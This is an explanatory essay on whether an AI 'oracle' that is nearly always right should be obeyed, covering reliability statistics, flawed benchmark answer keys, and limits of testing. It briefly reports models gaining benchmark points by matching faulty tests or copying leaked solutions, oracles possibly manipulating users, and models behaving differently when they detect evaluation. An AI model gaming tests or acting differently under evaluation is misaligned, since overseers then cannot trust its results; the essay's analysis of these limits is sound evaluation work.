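# Does a system that is always right deserve authority? Reliability, verification and trust in an oracle

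## The argument from being right to being obeyed

In writing on artificial intelligence, an oracle is a system that people use only to answer questions. It affects the world only when somebody reads an answer and acts on it. Most of the literature treats oracles as a way to keep a very capable system harmless, but a reliable oracle raises a different problem. If people have put questions to it for years and nobody has ever caught it in an error, checking its answers begins to look like a waste of time and overruling them like a mistake.

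The reasoning that leads from there to obedience has four steps.

1. The system is always right. (See below, and "What every test takes for granted".)
2. We can know that it is always right. (See "How much a spotless record can prove" and "Checking an answer you could not have found".)
3. If we know that a source is always right, we should believe it. (See "Whether a better source should replace your own judgement", "What happens to people who watch a nearly faultless machine", "Medical expert systems and their successors" and "How to match trust to reliability".)
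4. If we should believe a source, we should let it decide. (See "When the law presumes that the computer is right", "When the answer changes the outcome" and "Whether being right gives a right to decide".)

The argument is valid as it stands, so anyone who accepts all four steps has to accept that the system should decide. A critic must either reject a step or show that a phrase, most likely "always right", changes its meaning between steps.

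### Where the oracle comes from

The wiki of LessWrong, a forum that has long debated AI safety, credits the name "Oracle AI" to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The standard early treatment, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), defines an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worried that a machine far more intelligent than people could steer the future according to its own, possibly flawed, goals. The general problem of preventing this had proved harder than expected, and confining the machine to answers looked like a smaller problem. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

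Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares an oracle with two kinds of system that act. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue large aims in the world. How much an oracle differs from these in practice depends on what people do with its answers. If they carry out its every recommendation, it has much the same effects as a sovereign. Step 4 thus gives the machine back the power that the oracle proposal was meant to withhold.

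Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a related doubt in an early essay, *Dreams of Friendliness*. He asked whether an oracle would consider the consequences of its answers, and whether it would care about them as the questioner does and so warn of a loss. An oracle without that concern could answer every question correctly and still not mention a loss that the questioner had not thought to ask about.

Later work applied the idea to narrower machines. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) considers oracles for mathematics alone. It also describes precautions for oracles in general, such as allowing only yes-or-no answers, or resetting the system after each question so that it cannot manipulate its users over a long series of replies. The paper warns that even an oracle for a single subject could give answers that are hard to verify.

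*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) models an AI as an oracle that advises two opponents. In one of its games, a treasure lies in one of two places and each player picks a place to search. If both pick the same place, right or wrong, each is counted as getting half the treasure. Without advice, each player can expect half. If the oracle tells only one player where the treasure is, that player can expect three quarters. If it tells both, each can again expect half. The oracle's answer is true in either case and both players trust it, but its value to the player who asked depends on whether the other player hears it too.

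### Why the question has become practical

For most of this history, no machine was close to always being right about anything difficult. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recalls that five years ago OpenAI's researchers celebrated when a model scored 55% on a test of basic word problems, on which children between nine and twelve scored 60%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model of that name had scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. The company says that Astra "saturates" the test, meaning that its score leaves almost no room for improvement. Later that month, Astra solved the last problem in the set that no AI system had solved before, according to henry's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

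The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026) describes how a reporter gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the English reading and mathematics papers of South Korea's university entrance exam in November. The model answered all 74 questions correctly, in under five minutes by its own estimate.

Mathematics is a favourable case. As Mint points out, its answers are right or wrong, so a model can learn from its mistakes. Many of the questions people would most like to hand to an oracle, such as whether to operate or grant parole, do not have right or wrong answers in that sense.

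### The terms

The table fixes the words on which the argument depends.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | A system that people use only to answer questions, and on whose answers others then act | A station enquiry desk: the clerk names the platform, and the passenger walks to it |
| Domain | The range of questions and conditions that a reliability claim covers | A tide table covers one harbour for one year |
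| Reliability | The chance that an answer is correct, for a stated kind of question under stated conditions | A kitchen scale that weighs flour to the nearest gram 99 times in 100, on a level surface |
| Perfection | Never failing in a stated domain, however long the use lasts | A light switch that will work at every press for ever, which is more than having worked so far |
| Calibration, of a system | Stated confidence that matches the frequency of being right | Rain falls on seven in ten of the days to which a forecaster gave a 70% chance |
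| Calibration, of a user | Trust that matches the system's reliability | A cook relies on the oven's timer but not on its dial, because the dial reads low |
| Authority to be believed | A standing that gives others reason to accept what the source says | An experienced birdwatcher names a distant hawk |
| Authority to decide | A standing that gives others a duty to comply | A referee awards a penalty, and the players must accept it |

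The last two rows show that being right and being owed obedience can each occur without the other. Nobody owes the birdwatcher obedience, and the referee's penalty stands even when the replay shows that there was no foul. Philosophers call the birdwatcher's kind of standing epistemic authority and the referee's practical or political authority. Step 4 needs a principle for deriving practical authority from epistemic authority, and the shared word "authority" does not provide one.

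Authority to be believed also has several conditions. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adopts Christoph Jäger's definition, under which a source is an authority for a particular person, domain, time and purpose, such as gaining knowledge. The source must be in a much better position than that person and be able and prepared to help, and the person must correctly believe this. A pharmacist can therefore be an authority for a customer but not for another pharmacist. Philosophers disagree about how much the customer should then defer. Some argue for preemption, in which the authority's verdict replaces one's own reasons, while Lange defends a total evidence view, in which the verdict is one weighty reason among others.

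### What "always right" leaves out

The claim that a system is always right can be tested only if it specifies the questions, the conditions, the period and who marks the answers. The Korean result is useful because it specifies most of these. The test covered 28 English reading questions, without the listening section, and 46 mathematics questions. The model ran at its "High" effort setting on one set of papers, and the reporter checked its answers against the key published by the state institute. The Korea Times adds that this was not a controlled comparison of models, since settings and tool use differed. Leaving out these details turns a modest and quite believable claim into "Claude is always right at maths", for which there is no evidence.

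The ranking of AI models can change with the questions they are asked. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematical part of Epoch AI's capabilities index, but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Mathematics is not a single domain either. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents a test of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. A near-perfect score on Tier 4 does not guarantee any particular score on those problems.

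Conditions can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 tests a system in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that the same model, Astra, scored 99.9% when the set-up let it keep its internal reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard procedure, which removes that reasoning after every move. A buyer who saw only the higher score and used the model in a product without that memory would be relying on a claim about a different domain.

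The period that a track record covers is easy to overlook, because a product name suggests a stable object. A track record is the list of past answers that somebody could mark right or wrong, and it belongs to the version that produced those answers. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) records a model that was replaced after a week. The successor was better on most counts. Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* reports that factual errors fell from 11.4% to 7.7%, on prompts that OpenAI had made difficult on purpose and does not regard as typical use. But whether a track record carries over to the next version is an empirical question, and a version that is better on average can still make new mistakes on questions that the old one got right.

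A track record also depends on someone being able to mark the answers. School examinations have an official answer key, but research questions often have none. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that when AI systems were given a second batch of research-level problems called First Proof in June 2026, the best model got "six or seven" of the ten right, so the marking itself was probably in some doubt. In an extreme case that October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying much of modern physics, stands on firm mathematical footing. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, the proof runs to 1,147 pages, and the company has kept it private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before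 releasing it. The answer may well be right, but for now it cannot count towards anyone's track record.

A record can also look better than it is if the marker leaves out unanswered questions. In the Korean test, the free version of ChatGPT gave 32 right answers and two wrong ones in mathematics and marked the other 12 "unconfirmed". That is 94% of the questions it answered but 70% of the questions on the paper. A machine that replied "unconfirmed" to everything would never be wrong, but it would be useless. The 12 flags were still useful, since they showed users which answers needed checking. Perplexity, a rival service, made only one mistake in the whole test, on a geometry question, and reported only afterwards that it had not completed a reliable calculation.

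### Never wrong, hardly ever wrong, unable to be wrong

Even with the domain and the marker settled, people use "always right" for claims of very different strength.

"It has never been wrong so far" describes a finite list of past answers, which for Opus 5.5 has 74 entries. A machine with an independent 1% chance of error on each question would answer all 74 correctly almost half the time (0.99 to the power of 74 is about 0.48), so the list alone cannot distinguish an excellent machine from a flawless one.

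"It is very unlikely to be wrong" is a claim about the reliability of the next answer. If each answer has probability *r* of being correct, and errors are independent, the probability that *n* answers are all correct is *r* to the power of *n*. For any *r* below 1, this shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. At a reliability of 99.99%, a person who asks one question has a 0.01% chance of getting a wrong answer. An institution that asks ten thousand questions has about a 37% chance of getting no wrong answers, and one that asks a hundred thousand has almost no chance of doing so.

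The claim of perfection, "It cannot be wrong", requires *r* = 1. No number of marked answers can establish it. That would take an argument about how the machine works, like a mathematical proof that a simple procedure returns the correct result for every input.

In ordinary life, people go from seeing that a source has made no mistakes to believing that it can't make any, without noticing the change. Lange argues that opaque AI systems make this more likely because users see the successes but not the reasoning, and may assume that the system's answer already accounts for whatever they know. A human expert's limits are easier to detect.

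A defender of deference can drop the claim that the oracle is perfect and weaken step 3 only slightly. According to the track-record argument, which Lange sets out before disputing its conclusion, if a source is right more often than you are, mixing your own opinion into its verdict will tend to make you wrong more often. This applies, for example, if the source is right 95% of the time and you are right 80% of the time. Showing that the oracle could make a mistake therefore doesn't refute the claim that it makes fewer mistakes than you do.

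The difference between a machine that is hardly ever wrong and one that cannot be wrong barely affects the accuracy of the next answer, but it matters for whether to keep checks on the machine. Second opinions and rights of appeal exist partly to catch errors, and a machine that is right 99.99% of the time still makes some. That reason for keeping them disappears only if the machine cannot be wrong. Evidence that it is hardly ever wrong therefore does not justify abolishing appeals on the ground that there are no errors to catch.

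## How much a spotless record can prove

Step 2 of the argument says that we can know the system is always right, and the evidence for this is usually an error-free track record. Engineers who certify aircraft controls and nuclear shut-down systems have had to consider for decades how much such a record proves. Roughly, *n* correct answers in a row are strong evidence against error rates well above 1 in *n*, but almost no evidence against much lower rates.

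### The rule of three

Write *p* for the chance of a wrong answer, which is 1 minus the reliability *r*. The chance of *n* independent right answers in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last line uses the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. They say that *n* clean trials show "with 95% confidence" that the error rate is below 3/*n*. This means that if the error rate were above 3/*n*, a clean run of *n* trials would happen less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the error rate is below 3/*n*.

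For the 74 exam questions that Opus 5.5 answered correctly, the rule gives an upper limit of about 4% on the error rate. The true rate may be far lower, but 74 answers are too few to show it. Claiming 99.99% reliability would require about 30,000 correct answers in a row.

For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the standard example from safety engineering. A "demand" is an occasion when a safety system must act, such as to shut down a reactor. If the software handles 4,602 test demands without failing, an assessor can claim with 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000. This assumes that the tests resemble real use and that nobody marks a failure as a success.

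When Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, the target for its main software-based protection system was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then showed that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor had a simpler hardware system as a backup. The regulators accepted this less demanding target based on how the software had been developed and analysed. Engineers later ran enough realistic tests to support it statistically. Supporting the original target would have taken about 46,000 demands without a failure.

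The rule also holds only if the trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study software whose failures may come in clusters. In the extreme case, a failure always leads to another failure and a success to another success, so every test has the same result as the first. A program with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many there are, and a million passes are no stronger evidence than one. Testing an oracle on a thousand variations of one problem would come close to this.

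Salako and Zhao also consider an assessor who thinks failures are probably independent but allows a 5% chance that they cluster. They calculate the lowest confidence in a good failure rate that is consistent with these beliefs. As clean tests accumulate, this confidence rises to a peak, then falls towards zero. It falls because a sufficiently long clean run is very improbable if failures are independent and the failure rate is not zero, but quite probable if failures cluster, so the run becomes evidence of clustering. This is a worst case, and their preliminary results suggest that the problem shrinks if the assessor allows some chance that the software has no faults.

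### When one failure in a billion is too many

Some machines have to be so reliable that testing cannot come close to showing it. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through the example of a flight computer that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, during a ten-hour mission. If failures occur at a constant rate, the average time until the first one is

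10 hours ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 10¹⁰ hours,

or more than a million years. Engineers could test many copies at once, but with 10,000 copies the expected wait is still 114 years. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, add that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies. And this is only the wait for a single failure, which would give a very poor estimate of the rate.

A requirement of no more than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even that rate gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

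Use on this scale also supplies evidence that no test programme could. *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) reports that the Airbus A320 and its sister models had made some 80 million flights by 2013, averaging just under two hours each, and that the critical flight controls of Airbus fleets had apparently never failed. If we take that as roughly 150 million hours without failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. The record is extraordinary, but that limit is still some twenty times too high to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹, and the evidence became available only after passengers had taken the risk.

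A popular oracle could answer 150 million questions much faster than an airline fleet can fly 150 million hours. But it is doubtful how many of those answers would count as evidence of its reliability, because a wrong answer to a medical or legal question may go unnoticed for years, while a flight control failure is hard to miss.

An oracle can be easier to test than a flight computer, which must process ten or more inputs every second for hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for the same requirement drops from over a million years to about sixteen months. An oracle that advised a hospital board once a day could be tested this quickly if someone could mark its answers as fast as it produced them. Butler and Finelli note that marking often takes much longer than running the program.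 Looking back on the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is therefore now about the test equipment and the answer key rather than the number of tests.

### Why repairing faults does not rescue the estimate

When a program fails, developers usually find the fault, remove it and test again. It seems that this improvement should count when we judge the program's reliability. Engineers estimate the improvement with "reliability growth models", plotting how the failure rate falls as faults are removed and extending the curve to the present version.

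Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. The first program in the experiment failed on 98% of inputs with one bug removed, and on fewer than 0.1% with six removed. On a logarithmic scale the points lie roughly on a straight line, so they extended the line down to the failure rate that the flight computer needs. On this projection the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of running time. Across the six programs in the experiment, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These projections generously assume that the line stays straight far beyond the data.

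The faults in a program that cause frequent failures show up early, so those that remain rarely cause failures, and removing one improves the program only slightly. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the total running time at the 130th failure was nearly twelve times what it had been at the 40th, but the estimated time to the next failure had risen less than fourfold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

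A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad it might be. The only direct way to find out is to run the repaired program for a long time, which means starting the testing again. The cautious course is to keep counting the old failure and assume that the repair changed nothing. On one common set of assumptions, a single failure then raises the total number of test demands from 4,602 to 9,229, according to earlier figures reproduced in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025). Replacing one language model with another changes far more than repairing a few lines of code, so there is even less reason to carry over the old record.

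### From one clean run to the next

The rule of three puts an upper bound on the error rate, but a user may want to know more directly how likely the machine is to keep going without an error. This requires a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior (beliefs about the possible failure rates before the test) and updates it on the results.

Littlewood and Strigini ask what follows if a system has run for a time *t*₀ without failing and the assessor has no other information. They represent this ignorance with a flat prior, which gives equal weight to every failure rate λ from zero upwards. A system with rate λ survives the test with probability e^(−λ*t*₀). After the clean run, the assessor's belief in each rate is therefore proportional to that probability, and low rates gain at the expense of high ones. Averaging the chance of surviving a further time *t* over these updated beliefs gives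 a very simple result:

P(no failure for a further time *t*) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run without failure for some length of time has an even chance of running that long again. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a one in ten chance of lasting another 9,000. Even odds of a billion hours without failure therefore require a billion such hours already on record. The calculation is almost the same for questions, so 74 correct answers without an error give roughly even odds that the next 74 will all be correct.

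Hardly anyone knows as little about a system as the flat prior assumes. It gives as much weight to a system that fails many times an hour as to one that fails once a century, and Littlewood and Strigini call it "rather unrealistic". People who have built a system carefully will expect better of it, and they may be right, but then their conclusion rests mostly on that expectation. In one example, an assessor wants a 50% chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing, after a failure-free test of only 1,000 hours. One prior that would justify this already gave the system a 46% chance, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

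Someone who says an oracle's record convinced them that it is nearly perfect may therefore have been almost convinced beforehand. This can be reasonable, but the earlier belief then needs its own justification.

### The chance that it is perfect

Zhao and colleagues ask how likely it is that a system is perfect, meaning that its failure rate is exactly zero. For a system with a long life, this has an advantage over asking how low the failure rate is, because the rate needed falls as the number of demands grows. To be 99% sure of no failures, one needs a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000 for 100 demands and about 1 in a million for 10,000 demands. An assessor who is 99% sure that the system is perfect is at least 99% sure that it will not fail, however many demands it faces.

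The effect of a clean record on this belief is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose that you give the machine a 50% chance of being perfect and think that otherwise its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. It then passes 10,000 trials without an error. A perfect machine was certain to do this. An imperfect one had a chance of (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of perfection is

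0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.37) ≈ 0.73.

If the imperfect machine's failure rate is instead 1 in a million, it had a 99% chance of passing the same trials, so the clean record raises the probability of perfection only from 0.50 to 0.5025. The table continues both calculations.

| Clean trials | Belief in perfection if the alternative is 1 failure in 10,000 | Belief in perfection if the alternative is 1 failure in a million |
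|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.99995 | 0.52 |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 1 | 0.73 |
| 10,000,000 | Almost 1 | 0.99995 |

In both columns the belief approaches certainty, but only because the example allows no failure rate between the stated one and zero. Real assessors cannot usually rule out such rates. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider an assessor who can give only the probability that the system is perfect and the probability that its failure rate is above some threshold. If an assessor gives a 50% probability to perfection and 1% to a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, the remaining 49% could, in the worst case, all belong to failure rates too small for any test to detect. The probability of perfection would then never rise above about 50.5%, however many clean trials the system completed.

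That is probably too pessimistic. Few people believe that an imperfect program must have a failure rate of almost exactly zero. If the assessor instead spreads the 49% smoothly over the possible rates, Zhao and colleagues find that 100,000 clean trials raise the probability to about 0.96. They don't claim these numbers are realistic. The trials are the same in both cases, so the difference between 0.505 and 0.96 comes entirely from the assessor's assumptions.

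A good assumption can come from the system's design. A very short program that does one simple thing may well contain no faults, and an engineer who has read every line has reason to think so without relying on tests. A formal proof can strengthen that reason. This is why Zhao and colleagues think that perfection can be easier to believe in than a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Anyone who claims such a tiny rate seems to concede that the system has faults while claiming to know, with implausible precision, how rarely they cause a failure.

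Another source of evidence is the record of similar systems from the same developers, but Littlewood and Strigini show that this helps less than one might expect. If we start out knowing nothing about how good a method is, and it then succeeds *n* times out of *n*, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or about 92% after ten successes. Even this estimate assumes that the new product is like the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of how alike two programs are. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, add that nobody knows for certain which of the earlier products were perfect. At best, people know that they ran for a long time without failing.

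Neither source gives much support to the claim that a large language model is perfect. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted in training, so nobody can read through its design and find it simple. The earlier models in its family also all made mistakes.

### Backing up a complex machine with a simple one

The argument from simplicity can still help indirectly, if a simple system backs up the complex one. A reactor might have two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. Multiplying their failure rates is valid only if they fail independently. In that case, two systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together once in a million. But experiments have shown that separately written programs often do not fail independently. Some demands are harder than others, and a demand that causes one program to fail is more likely to cause the other to fail too.

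Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby found a way round this, which Zhao and colleagues (2018) explain. Let system A be complex and certainly imperfect, with a known failure rate. Let system B be so simple that it may be perfect. Then

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is not perfect).

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000. The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether B is perfect does not change from one demand to the next. A difficult demand may make A more likely to fail, but it cannot make a perfect B imperfect. The bound is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

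In practice, the assessor will not know either number exactly. Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo later showed that the assessor can still multiply the two numbers and add the doubts about them. An assessor who is 95% confident in each of the figures above can be at least 90% confident in the figure of 1 in 100,000.

This is probably the most promising way to use a very reliable but opaque oracle, though it does not suit every question. In a reactor, either system can trigger a shutdown, which is the safe action. An oracle needs an equivalent, such as a simple program that can reject a wrong answer and leave the matter undecided. Such a program is feasible for a train timetable, where it can check that no two trains occupy the same track, but it is hard to imagine one for a parole decision.

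### Newer methods and what they assume

Salako and Muhammad show how much a conclusion drawn from a limited record depends on its assumptions. Suppose an assessor wants to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands correctly. If the assessor starts by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. If the assessor specifies only how likely the failure rate is to fall into each of three broad bands, Salako and Muhammad use the least favourable beliefs consistent with those probabilities. The number then rises to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the bands begin and end. With some choices of bands, a single failure puts the target permanently out of reach. The method still assumes independent demands and a constant failure rate, and the assessor still has to justify the bands.

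Another approach uses no prior beliefs. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) applies a statistical technique called conformal prediction to AI systems that users can query but not inspect. A tester asks the system each question several times, perhaps ten, and takes the most common answer. A person then marks these answers for a random batch of 50 to 100 questions. The "reliability level" is the number of questions whose most common answer was correct, divided by one more than the number of questions in the batch. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 94.6% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

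A spotless batch of *n* questions supports a guarantee of at most *n*/(*n* + 1), so no finite batch can support a guarantee of 100%. For 74 questions the limit is 98.7%, and reaching 99.99% would take 9,999 correct answers out of 9,999. The rule of three gave only 96% for the same 74 answers. The conformal guarantee is less demanding because it holds on average over all the batches the tester might have drawn. A tester who happens to draw an easy batch will overrate the system.

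Mouzouni calls the guarantee "distribution-free", meaning that it does not depend on what kinds of questions people ask or how the system goes wrong. It does require that the questions in the batch and later ones be drawn at random from the same source. It also applies only to the questions as a whole, so a system with a reliability level of 95% might be right about nearly all routine questions and wrong about most unusual ones.

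Both methods count answers only as right or wrong, so a clean record contains no information about near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to recover some of that information. A language model's output is partly random, so one can estimate the probability that a test query will produce a given bad response, even if that probability is too small for the response to appear in an ordinary test. From the highest of these probabilities, the method projects how likely the worst query is to produce the bad response when the number of queries grows from a small test to full public use. It does this with extreme-value statistics, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

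Projecting from the worst test queries could warn a developer about failures that nobody has yet seen, which no count of clean answers can do. But the result is a forecast, not an upper limit. It relies on the pattern among those queries continuing far beyond the test, and on the test having included enough dangerous queries to reveal that pattern. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests building test sets from past usage, in the hope that future queries will resemble it.

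## What every test takes for granted

Every calculation in the last section began with a list of answers that somebody had marked right or wrong. Anyone who uses such a list to predict the next answer assumes that the answer key was correct, that the system behaves in use as it did under test, and that the check does not make the same mistakes as the system. Adding more questions of the same kind does not make any of these assumptions more likely to be true.

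### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose a test has 100 questions and its answer key is wrong on five of them. A system that answers every question correctly scores 95%. Another system answers 95 correctly and repeats the key's five mistakes, so it scores 100%. Any score above 95% proves that a system made errors, because it must have matched the key on at least one question where the key is wrong. Someone who didn't know the key had mistakes would conclude that the second system was flawless and that the first had made five errors.

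Even carefully made tests have faulty answer keys. FrontierMath, whose hardest tier GPT-6 Astra has nearly saturated, consists of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch released a new version in June that addressed errors in 42% of them. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 of the original 350 problems as corrected and 12 as removed. In the hardest tier, the errors affected 19 of the 50 problems. If correct answers to all 19 would have been marked wrong, a perfect system would have scored only 62% on that tier.

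*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong post, reports that the first sample problem Epoch published made no sense as stated, and that apparently nobody had told the authors. The mathematician who wrote the problem confirmed the mistake.

A faulty answer key does less harm to comparisons between systems. Correcting FrontierMath raised the models' scores but left their ranking broadly similar, according to a summary of Epoch's posts in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A buyer could have used the old version to choose between two models without much risk, but not to support a claim that either model was always right.

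In programming, the answer key is usually a set of automatic tests. SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real problems from open-source software projects and accepts a repair if it passes tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned. In one case, the tests required a function with a particular name, so a working repair that used another name failed.

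That percentage does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If nobody could solve those without inside information, the highest possible score without it was about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the problem did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about it from the software's later release notes. That material was probably in its training data. Real models can therefore gain points by matching a faulty answer key, as the system that scores 100% does.

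An audit that starts from failures will mostly find tests that are too strict, because when a test is too lenient, a bad repair passes and nobody looks at it again. OpenAI's next audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covered SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 tasks that the company had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if the estimate is right, at least a tenth of the set must be broken tasks that this model passed.

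The auditors disagreed too. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, while teams of five engineers judged 249 broken. They differed most over lenient tests, which the engineers flagged in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, describes a separate audit that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

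When a strong system and its examiners disagree, somebody has to decide which is wrong. Suppose again that the answer key is wrong on 5% of questions, and that the system and the key make their mistakes independently. The table shows the share of disagreements in which the key would be wrong, leaving out the few questions that both get wrong.

| System's true error rate | Share of disagreements in which the key is wrong |
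|---|---|
| 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 98% |

The better the system, the more reason there is to think the key is wrong when the two differ. But to use the table, an examiner must already know the system's error rate, which is what the test was meant to measure. The test measures only how often the system and the key disagree. A disagreement rate of 6% fits a system that is wrong 1% of the time and a key that is wrong 5% of the time, and it fits the reverse equally well. A defender of the oracle and a sceptic can therefore both cite the same result as support.

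Settling the matter requires a third source, and for hard questions that takes a lot of expert time. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, suggest asking what an examiner could cite to defend a verdict. They reviewed 83 studies in which language models write the checks for software or judge its output directly. If a program reports that 1900 was not a leap year, an examiner can defend marking this correct by citing the calendar rule. In just over half of the studies, the verdict was not based on a written specification like this. Mughal and Bilal argue that an examiner whose verdict comes only from a model's training has little to defend it with when the system being marked disagrees. They do not claim to have measured how often verdicts without a specification are wrong.

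### Behaviour under test and behaviour in use

Even with a perfect answer key, a test covers only the questions the testers chose. Suppose an oracle gets 99.9% of routine questions right and 80% of unusual ones. If 1% of the test questions are unusual, it scores 99.7%. If 30% of the questions people later ask it are unusual, it is right 93.9% of the time. The same system is then wrong about twenty times as often in use as it was on the test.

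Some shift of this kind is nearly unavoidable for an oracle. Testers can use only questions whose answers somebody knows or can work out, but people most need an oracle for questions that nobody can answer. A perfect record on the first kind is relevant to the second, but how relevant depends on how alike they are, which is hard to judge without the missing answers.

The system may also respond to the test itself. Researchers have found that language models sometimes behave differently when something about a conversation suggests an evaluation. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what a tester can conclude if this is possible. The paper is about alignment, meaning whether a system follows the aims and rules its makers intended, but its reasoning applies equally to whether a system answers correctly. It uses the term "normative indistinguishability" for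 cases in which systems with different underlying aims or rules look exactly the same to the evaluator. Its main theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes only a finite part of what the system could do.
2. The system can respond to signals that tend to differ between test and use, such as the format of the questions.
3. Two possible systems exist that behave identically under test and differently elsewhere.

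Given these assumptions, the evaluator cannot tell from any test of that kind which of the two systems is being tested. The probability of any test transcript depends on the evaluator's questions and on how likely the system is to give each answer. Both systems give each answer with the same probability, so they are equally likely to produce any given transcript, no matter how many times the test is repeated.

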